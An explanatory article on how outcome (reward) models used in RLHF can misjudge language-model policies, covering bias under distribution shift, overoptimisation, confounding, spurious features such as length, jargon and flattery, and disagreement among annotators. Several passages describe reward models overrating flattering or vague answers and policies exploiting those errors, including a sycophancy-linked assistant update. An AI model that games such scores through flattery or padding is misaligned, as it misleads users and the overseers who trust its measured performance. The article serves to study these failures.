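# Why outcome models alone can fail when optimising language models: biased reward predictions and the evidence

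## What is an outcome model, and how is a language model trained on its predictions?

An outcome model is a statistical model that predicts how people will respond to something. A hospital might use one to predict whether patients will recover under a treatment, and an advertiser might use one to predict clicks. In language model training, an outcome model predicts how people will respond to a text, such as how many stars a reader would give it or how likely a reader would be to prefer it to another text. The term comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score, researchers call the same predictor a reward model. Researchers in mathematical reasoning use the term "outcome reward model" for something different, a model that checks final answers.

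A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so it learns to reproduce bad text as well as good. Developers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further towards a narrower goal, such as writing text that readers find helpful. Asking people to judge every text used in fine-tuning would cost too much, so developers collect a limited set of human responses, fit an outcome model to predict them, and use its predictions in place of further human responses. When the responses are comparisons between texts and the fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

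### Notation

Here x is a prompt and y is a text that answers it. Some datasets have no prompts, in which case we omit x. The language model being trained is a policy π, which gives each text a probability π(y | x). The reference policy π_ref is the model or process that produced the texts people responded to, and is often also where training starts.

The true reward r(x, y) is the average response we would see if everyone in the target population read the text. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, define it using potential outcomes. Each person has a response they would give to each possible text, though we never observe most of these responses. The true reward differs from the average rating in a dataset, which covers only the people who happened to read the text. If the people who rate hate speech are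 those who seek it out, hateful posts can have good ratings but a poor true reward.

The outcome model r̂(x, y) is a prediction of r, and its error is e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y).

The rest of the definitions use an invented example in which a shop's automatic assistant can answer a complaint with a plain reply (A) or a gushing one (B). If all customers rated both replies out of five, A would average 3 and B would average 2. An outcome model fitted to ratings of other messages correctly predicts 3 for A but predicts 4 for B, so the prediction error e is 0 for A and +2 for B. The reference policy sends A 80% of the time and B 20%.

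### Single texts and pairs

Human responses come in two forms. In the first, which Lin and colleagues call direct outcome datasets, each record pairs one text with one number, such as the upvotes on a Reddit post or the stars on an Amazon review. In one dataset they use, respondents read a short text about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong and then rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong. An outcome model for such data is fitted in the ordinary way, by learning to predict the number from the text. For the Hong Kong dataset, a linear regression on counts of word categories predicted the ratings better than a large language model did.

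Companies have a lot of this kind of data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI assistant will give a message a "love" reaction. The model was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which had that reaction. It often gave high scores to warm, empathetic farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful at most for tone and style. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

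The second form is the comparison, which records which of two answers to a prompt a person preferred. Most work on RLHF uses comparisons, partly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical case. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking provided a comparison for every pair of answers, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

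A choice between two answers is not yet a score for either. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes each answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit a reward model, developers look for the function r̂ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), with y_w the winning and y_l the losing answer. A pair in which r̂ puts the winner 2 points ahead adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair in which r̂ puts the winner 2 points behind adds 2.13.

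Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each predicted choice the same. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in causal terms that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arose, the data identify the difference between two rewards but not the rewards themselves. This does not harm training, since a shift that is the same for all answers to a prompt does not change which policy is best. But somebody has to choose the zero point before an average score means anything. The InstructGPT team chose it so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

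### The value of a policy

The value of a policy is the average true reward of the texts it produces:

V(π) = E_π[r(x, y)].

The symbol E_π stands for an average over prompts and over texts drawn from π. For the shop's reference policy, V is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Developers do not know r, so they commonly put the outcome model's predictions in its place. The result is the plug-in value,

E_π[r̂(x, y)],

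which for the same policy comes to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, call this the direct method. Their setting was advertising and health care, where the records show what happened after the advertisement or treatment that somebody chose and never what would have happened after the others.

Importance weights can also be used to estimate the value of a new policy from real responses to old texts, without an outcome model. The importance weight of a text is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data, w = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Suppose the shop wants to know how customers would rate a policy that sends A and B equally often. The weight of A is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weight of B is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Among 100 past customers, 80 received A and rated it 3 on average,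 while 20 received B and rated it 2 on average. The weighted average is (80 × 0.625 × 3 + 20 × 2.5 × 2)/100 = 2.5, which is exactly the value of the new policy, whereas the plug-in value is 3.5. However, each rating of B now counts two and a half times, so the estimate depends heavily on only 20 customers.

### Training on the predictions

RLHF maximises the plug-in value minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

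maximise over π: E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over texts from the new policy, of the logarithm of the importance weight. It is zero when the policy has not changed, and about 0.22 for the move from 80/20 to 50/50. The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers.

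This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each text's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the shop, β = 1 raises the share of reply B from 20% to 40%, and β = 0.25 raises it to 93%. For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible texts, so developers approach the solution by other routes.

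Two later papers describe the same set-up and differ mainly in their symbols. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideas of Dudík and colleagues to comparisons, whereas Lin and colleagues work with single numerical outcomes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the KL penalty within the value. The notation of Lin and colleagues, in which X is the text and Y is the reader's response, is the most likely to cause confusion.

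| Here | Lin and colleagues | Dudík and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text y | X | action a | y | y |
| policy π | P^f | π | π | π |
| policy behind the data, π_ref | P^R | p | π_ref | π_ref |
| true reward r | g | ϱ | r⋆ | r⋆ |
| outcome model r̂ | ĝ | ϱ̂ | r̂ | r_φ |
| error e | no symbol | Δ | no symbol | no symbol |
| value V | V(f) | V^π | J(π) | V, less the KL penalty |

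Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), works in rounds. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network predicts the score, and the actual score minus the predicted one is the advantage. PPO then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of choices with a positive advantage and lowering the rest. The model changes during these passes but the batch doesn't, so PPO multiplies each choice's advantage by an importance weight, which is the choice's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the batch. PPO clips this weight, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes any gain from pushing it further in one round. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random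 policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Clipping restrains the change only within each round, so the InstructGPT team also deducted the KL penalty from the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word), which restrained the model's total distance from its starting point.

Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The reference model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In the shop example, customers receive reply B whenever at least one of the drafts is B, which happens 59% of the time with n = 4 and 97% of the time with n = 16. Picking the best answer therefore creates a new policy, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL divergence of this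 policy from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had used this bound as if it were the exact value. For n = 4 in the shop, the bound is 0.64 and the true divergence is 0.36. The two are close when every possible text is improbable, as long texts usually are, and n is not too large.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model. They turn the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and with it the incomputable Z(x). What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the recorded pairs:

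−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the language model's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. The language model therefore also serves as the reward model, and training needs no newly generated text.

Lin and colleagues connect PPO to the older statistical literature. Without the clipping and auxiliary terms, PPO maximises the average of w × r̂ over texts from an earlier policy π₀, where w = π/π₀. The probabilities under π₀ cancel, so the average equals E_π[r̂], the plug-in value. RLHF in this form is therefore outcome modelling, with the direct method used to produce policies rather than judge them. PPO's importance weights multiply predictions, not ratings from real customers as in the shop's calculation, so they correct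 for which policy wrote the texts but not for errors in r̂.

With β = 0.25, training raises the shop's plug-in value from 3.2 to 3.93 but lowers its true value from 2.8 to 2.07. An engineer who watched only the predictions would report a success. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimisation" to mean pursuing a learned score (the proxy reward) until the stand-in for the truth (the gold reward) falls. Our example has only two invented replies, so it isn't evidence about real language models. But on the Hong Kong texts, Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on an outcome model alone did worse than one fine-tuned on the dataset's texts without optimising for any response.

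## When does an outcome model misjudge the value of a policy?

Suppose an engineer has a finished policy and an outcome model, and wants to know how good the policy's texts are. No further training takes place, so the policy stays fixed. The gap between the plug-in value and the true value is the average error:

E_π[r̂] − V(π) = E_π[r̂ − r] = E_π[e].

This gap is the bias of the plug-in value, and it can differ between policies even when the outcome model is the same. In the shop, the model's only error is that it overestimates the reward of the gushing reply B by 2. The bias is therefore 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the reference policy, which sends B to 20% of customers, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for a policy that sends B to half of them. The bias can also be zero when the model is wrong about individual texts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

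Developers usually have human responses only to texts from the reference policy. To see what those texts reveal about another policy, multiply and divide by π_ref:

E_π[e] = Σ π(y | x) e(x, y) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] · e(x, y) = E_π_ref[w e],

where the sums run over texts y and an average over prompts is understood. The bias is the average, over the old texts, of importance weight times error. The step needs a condition that Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, state for their own setting: the old policy must give some probability to everything the new one might do. A language model gives every text some probability, so the condition holds on paper, but a text with a probability of one in a billion will not turn up in the data.

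The usual test of an outcome model averages the squared error over held-out texts from π_ref, and there every text counts once. In the bias, a text counts w times. Since the weights average 1 over the old texts, the bias also splits into two parts:

E_π[e] = E_π_ref[e] + Cov_π_ref(w, e).

Adjusting the outcome model until its errors average zero on its own data removes only the first part. The covariance remains, and it is positive whenever the model tends to overrate the texts that the new policy writes more often.

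### An example with three kinds of answer

The shop example has only two replies, and its outcome model is badly wrong about one of them. A slightly larger invented example is closer to what developers face. In it, a language model answers a prompt in one of three ways, and rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward r | Prediction r̂ | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
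| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 |

The starting policy has a true value of 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.523 and a predicted value of 0.532, so the bias is 0.009. The root mean squared error is √(0.01 × 0.9²) = 0.09.

By most checks, the model in the table looks excellent on its own data. It predicts 99 answers in 100 exactly and puts only 2% of randomly drawn pairs in the wrong order. A developer who tests it on 100 fresh answers has a 37% chance of drawing no flattering answer and so finding no error. The one warning sign is its root mean squared error, which is barely lower than the 0.096 of a model that predicts 0.523 for every answer. All of its squared error comes from the one answer in 100 that it predicts wrongly.

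A policy that writes only flattering answers gives them an importance weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Its true value is 0.1 and its predicted value is 1.0, so the bias grows from 0.009 to 0.9.

How bad can it get? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by the average importance weight of the texts the new policy writes, C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref]. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits the bias:

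|E_π[e]| ≤ √C(π) × (root mean squared error on π_ref).

The all-flattering policy has C = 100, so the limit on its bias is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, and its actual bias equals that limit. A policy that writes only good answers has C = 11.1 and a limit of 0.3, but its actual bias is zero. Poor coverage therefore allows a large bias but doesn't guarantee one. The bias depends on whether the model misjudges the texts the new policy favours, and the test error on old texts is a poor guide to that.

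### Fitting a model for one policy and using it on another

Dudík and colleagues gave the basic explanation in 2011. The reward estimate "is formed without the knowledge of π", the new policy, so it may be accurate mainly where accuracy is irrelevant to that policy's value. Least squares minimises the average squared error over the data, and in the example an error on ordinary answers adds 90 times as much to that average as an equal error on flattering ones. A model with limited flexibility will therefore fit the ordinary answers first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called for reward models that are accurate in situations the trained system has never visited, but noted that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data.

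Even with unlimited data, a reward model can misjudge a policy's value. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model that best fits comparisons between the starting policy's texts is generally not the one that best fits comparisons between a later policy's texts. For example, a cruder model for the three answers that detects only warmth has to give good and flattering answers the same score. On the starting policy's data the best score is (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1)/0.10 = 0.73, and the model has no bias on that policy. For a policy that writes good and flattering answers equally often, the best score is 0.45, so a developer who kept 0.73 would overstate that policy's value by 0.28. Ackermann and colleagues' argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces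 people's true rewards. If one did, enough data with full coverage would lead to it, and it would be the best fit for every policy.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured the bias for five fixed language-model policies. Each policy answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every answer, and GPT-5's scores counted as the truth. The researchers adjusted the cheap model's scores to match GPT-5's on answers by the base policy, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and then tested the adjustment on the other four policies. It carried over without detectable bias to a second run of the same model, to a larger Llama model and to the base model with a different system prompt. The fifth policy gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers, and its adjusted scores were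 too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the prompts were the same for every policy, only the change in the answers can explain the difference. GPT-5's scores are not human responses, and few developers would deploy a policy built to be unhelpful, so the result shows that such a bias can occur, but not how large it usually is. In a less artificial test in the same paper, which used unit tests as the truth, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own solutions to coding problems by 0.065 on average.

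### Errors that more data does not remove

The plug-in value can be biased and still have low variance, meaning that it would change little if somebody repeated the sampling. Dudík and colleagues showed that, for a given outcome model, the plug-in value's variance has no term for the randomness of individual ratings or for the old policy, whereas the variance of an importance-weighted average of real outcomes has both. Low variance makes a biased estimate look trustworthy. If an engineer draws 10,000 answers from the starting policy and averages their predicted rewards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.530 to 0.534 and misses the true value of 0.523. For the all-flattering policy, every answer scores 1.0, so the interval has no width, and the estimate is wrong by 0.9. When Landesberg and Narayan used the cheap judge's unadjusted scores, the 95% intervals never contained the true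 value in 50 repetitions with different random samples.

An outcome model also inherits error from the data used to fit it. Some of this is sampling error, which arises because the developers collected only 10,000 ratings and shrinks as they collect more. But the crude warmth model's score would converge to 0.73 even with infinite data, and the error that remains is misspecification.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two in a bound for least squares. Suppose a developer picks from a finite set F of candidate models, at least one of which is within ε of the truth on every text. Let C_max be the largest importance weight and n the number of labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error on the new policy's texts is at most a constant times

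C_max ε² + C_max log(|F|/δ)/n.

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. The first term reflects a real limitation of least squares rather than a loose proof. Even with infinite data, least squares can end up with a squared error of almost exactly C_max ε² when a candidate with an error of only ε² was available.

The three answers show how this happens. A model that overrates every answer by 0.09 has the same root mean squared error on the starting policy's answers as the model in the table. They therefore fit equally well by least squares, and a tiny change in the numbers would lead to the model in the table being chosen. On the all-flattering policy, that model is off by 0.9 and the other by 0.09. The proof by Amortila and colleagues uses a similar pair of models, one with its error spread evenly and the other with its error concentrated on the answers the new policy favours.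 They also designed a fitting method that avoids the multiplication by C_max, provided some candidate model is nearly right everywhere.

Developers rarely know whether their class of outcome models can represent the true outcomes. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) observe that when it cannot, the resulting bias is generally hard to quantify from data. They consider this a reason to distrust estimates based on regression alone. Corrections such as the doubly robust estimate therefore use real outcomes to adjust the model's predictions.

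### A biased value is not always a bad choice

The model that overrates every answer by 0.09 gets every policy's value wrong by 0.09, yet it puts all answers and all policies in the right order. More generally, suppose the plug-in value favours policy π₂ over policy π₁. Then E_π₂[r̂] ≥ E_π₁[r̂], and writing each side as true value plus bias gives

V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ E_π₂[e] − E_π₁[e].

The loss from choosing wrongly cannot exceed the difference between the two biases, however large the biases themselves are.

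Estimated values can rank policies correctly without showing whether any of them is safe, so whether their absolute accuracy matters depends on the purpose. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with choosing treatment policies from hospital records, leaves out the squared error of the estimates because they only need to correlate well with the true values. But *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that someone about to deploy a policy may need its absolute value to judge the cost and danger.

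In Landesberg and Narayan's results, the unadjusted scores ranked policies well but estimated their values poorly. They put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order, even though their intervals never contained the true value. Adjustment cut the typical error in a policy's value from 0.083 to 0.022 (leaving out the unhelpful policy) but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only to 92%. The unhelpful policy still ranked last despite the 0.31 overestimate of its value.

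Even a small error can change which answer is chosen. If two answers have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 and the model swaps them, an error of 0.01 is enough to make a best-of-n sampler choose the worse one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a low squared error does not guarantee an accurate ranking, nor the reverse. Multiplying every true reward by a large number gives predictions with a huge squared error and a perfect ranking. When one answer is excellent and the rest are almost equally good, a tiny random error scrambles the order of the rest. If the excellent answer has a probability of 10%, at least 20% of random pairs end up in the wrong order, however small the squared error becomes. But swapping nearly equal answers lowers the true reward only slightly, so a count of misordered pairs can exaggerate the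 harm.

An outcome model can rank every text correctly and still rank two policies wrongly, because a policy's value is an average and so depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose a model predicts 0.1 for flattering answers, 0.5 for ordinary ones and 1.0 for good ones, and its only error is that good answers are truly worth 0.8. A policy that always gives ordinary answers has a true value of 0.5, and one that mixes good and flattering answers equally has a true value of 0.45. The model predicts 0.5 for the first and 0.55 for the second, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

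Sriraman and Block question whether average reward is the right target. When people only compare answers, it is unclear whether there is a true numerical reward or only a ranking, so they judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the reference policy, with ties counting half. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate if the model misorders few pairs. They also prove that when rewards are unbounded, a low rate of misordered pairs does not limit the loss in average reward. Average reward is still meaningful for developers who have ratings, clicks or purchases. The three-answer model also misjudges win rate, predicting that the all-flattering policy wins 99.5% of comparisons when it actually wins 0.5%.

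Ranking accuracy depends on the policy too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that the accuracy developers measure on public benchmarks can mislead, because benchmark answers may differ substantially from those of the policy in training. If a policy gives ordinary and flattering answers equally often, half of all pairs contain one of each, and the model that misorders 2% of pairs from the starting policy misorders all of these. The other half are pairs of identical answers, which need no ranking.

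## What makes the predictions wrong in the first place?

Many of an outcome model's errors come from how the ratings arise or what they measure, and collecting more ratings of the same kind often does not remove these errors.

### Confounding

Person i's potential outcome, R_i(y), is the rating they would give to text y. The true reward, r(y) = E[R_i(y)], is the average rating over the whole target population, whereas an outcome model learns E[R_i(y) | person i read y], the average among readers. The two averages are equal if whether people read a text is unrelated to how they would rate it. Under confounding, a hidden factor affects both what people read and how they respond, so the two averages differ.

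In the hate-speech example from Lin and colleagues, the hidden factor is whether people use hate speech themselves. With invented numbers, suppose 10% of the population would give a hateful post five stars and everyone else would give it one. The true reward is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. If half of the first group read and rate the post but only 2% of the others do, the ratings average 3.9, and a million more ratings gathered the same way would also average 3.9. A developer who used such ratings to train a language model to avoid hate speech would be rewarding some of it.

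The standard remedy is to assign texts to readers at random. On crowdsourcing platforms, annotators rate whichever texts the platform assigns them, so Lin and colleagues treat the resulting datasets as randomised experiments. However, randomisation makes the two averages agree only for the people who take part. If the annotators' tastes differ from those of the eventual users, the ratings will still be misleading.

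Companies that collect feedback from a chat assistant cannot easily randomise which prompts users judge, because users write their own. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar extend the potential outcomes framework to this case by treating a prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the user's choice as the outcome. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer the detailed ones because of their profession. A reward model given only the texts can learn that jargon improves medical answers in general, and will overrate it in an answer to a worried patient.

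Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of the data, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already added simulated choices so that every pair had a label for both goals. Using these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the labeller's goal, from half of the 30,000 training comparisons to all of them. The table gives the percentage of choices on new pairs that reward models predicted correctly when given the labeller's goal as an input. Guessing would score 50%. The "adversarial" design has a separate output for each goal and a penalty that discourages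 the rest of the network from encoding the goal.

| Training pairs where prompt matches goal | Standard model, matching test pairs | Adversarial, matching | Standard, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| 90% | 64.2 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 64.1 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

All the training sets were the same size, so the standard model's fall from 60.0% to 54.9% on mismatched pairs comes from the mixture of data, not the amount. When prompt and goal always match, the data contain no examples of how someone who wants helpful answers would judge answers to a harmful request. More data of the same kind would not add any, and the adversarial design no longer helped in this case.

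The problem is harder in real systems, because nobody records which goal a user had in mind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices. The review *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) mentions a proposal based on instrumental variables, which are factors that change which texts people see but affect their responses in no other way.

### Features that accompany approval

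Randomly assigning readers to texts doesn't reveal which features of a text they liked. For instance, complete answers tend to be long, so a model that rewards only length will predict many choices correctly but overrate long answers that contain little.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of mistake with simulated robots. They used a known reward to generate about 52,000 comparisons between robot movements, fitted a reward model to those comparisons and trained a robot on the model's scores. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction predicted success about as well as moving closer to the mouth. The reward model ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, yet it also rewarded moving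 the spoon behind the patient's head. The robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model had a test accuracy of 92.8%, but the robot trained with it succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 97% for a robot trained with the true reward. Both reward models scored the failing robot above the successful one, so the failures came from the rewards, not from the robots' training. Enlarging the dataset did not fix the itch-scratching robot, but giving the reward model a ready-made signal for "scratched" improved the robot greatly. The reward models were small networks that read lists of measurements, so we can infer little about language models from the size of these failures.

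Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a milder version of the problem in text. They used answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction-following score. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in 15,000 training pairs. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on test pairs where the more truthful answer was worse at following instructions. On test pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation between the two scores in the full dataset is 0.63.

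More data would eventually fix the problem in this case, because the reward model can learn from pairs in which the two qualities conflict. If the scores follow a bell curve, such pairs make up 50% of the data when the qualities are uncorrelated and still 14% when the correlation is 0.9, so a higher correlation only slows the learning. No amount of data could separate two features that always occurred together.

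Researchers can test whether a feature causes approval by changing only that feature in a text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The choices of four reward models differed from the majority's on 39% of pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation with approval was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so the reward model gave higher scores to features that people mildly disliked.

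The reward models' training data partly explain the errors. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. For lists the figure was 65.5%, but reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs that tested lists, which suggests that readers really do like them. A preference for formatting is therefore not always an error. The evidence is limited because the rewrites may have changed more than the intended feature, and all four reward models were trained on the same collection of data. Still, the natural remedy is to train on pairs that differ in one feature, and adding such pairs reduced the disagreement between reward models and people to 32.5%.

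### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a single score, but some patterns of choice fit no set of scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. A third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can match this, because scores that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Even with more data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for choices that split 67 to 33.

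Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can reproduce every majority preference if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random, with limits on how strongly the draw can favour any answer, and even one cycle among thousands of answers counts as a failure.

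Cycles look less common in real data. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) found very few cyclic triples in most of its datasets, which came from elections, joke ratings and a video game. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI judge compared every pair among 80 responses, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cyclic, whereas random choices would produce 25%. Cycles are probably a smaller source of error than the theorem suggests, although one consistent judge does not prove that groups are consistent.

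Disagreement can do more harm when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users choose between answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores the answer with it 1.39 points lower.

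The model goes wrong here because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, rank answers by their average reward. Numerical ratings can if people use the scale in similar ways, since least squares converges to the average. Comparisons also give the right order if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Errors arise when opinion is unusually divided on some answers, like the one about the grant.

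If labellers compare all pairs equally often and the model is flexible enough, its scores follow the Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an answer can beat every rival head to head and still not get the highest score. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% in the order B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against either rival. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the higher score. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers were compared.

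Mixing choices made for different goals has similar effects to mixing choices made by different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpful half of the HH-RLHF dataset, the harmless half and the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The combined data did not indicate which goal lay behind each choice.

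*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that developers cannot identify such groups of annotators from comparisons between two answers, and need rankings of at least three. Careless annotators can also share a bias. In harm ratings that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined, the least consistent annotators were more permissive. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. Hiring more annotators from the same pool would average out their random mistakes but not their leniency.

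### Who gives feedback

Ratings of a chat assistant come only from users who choose to click. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an answer and 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 10% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 users, 14 click up and 30 click down, so an answer that most people like gets 32% approval. Assigning answers at random would not remove this bias, because the selection happens after people have read them. Collecting more clicks at the same rates would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 32%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been.

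Companies can also use implicit feedback, such as whether a user copies or shares an answer. This feedback costs nothing to collect, but it doesn't show why a user did nothing. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a user copies an answer exactly when the user likes it and is inclined to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have disliked it, or liked it but had no reason to copy it.

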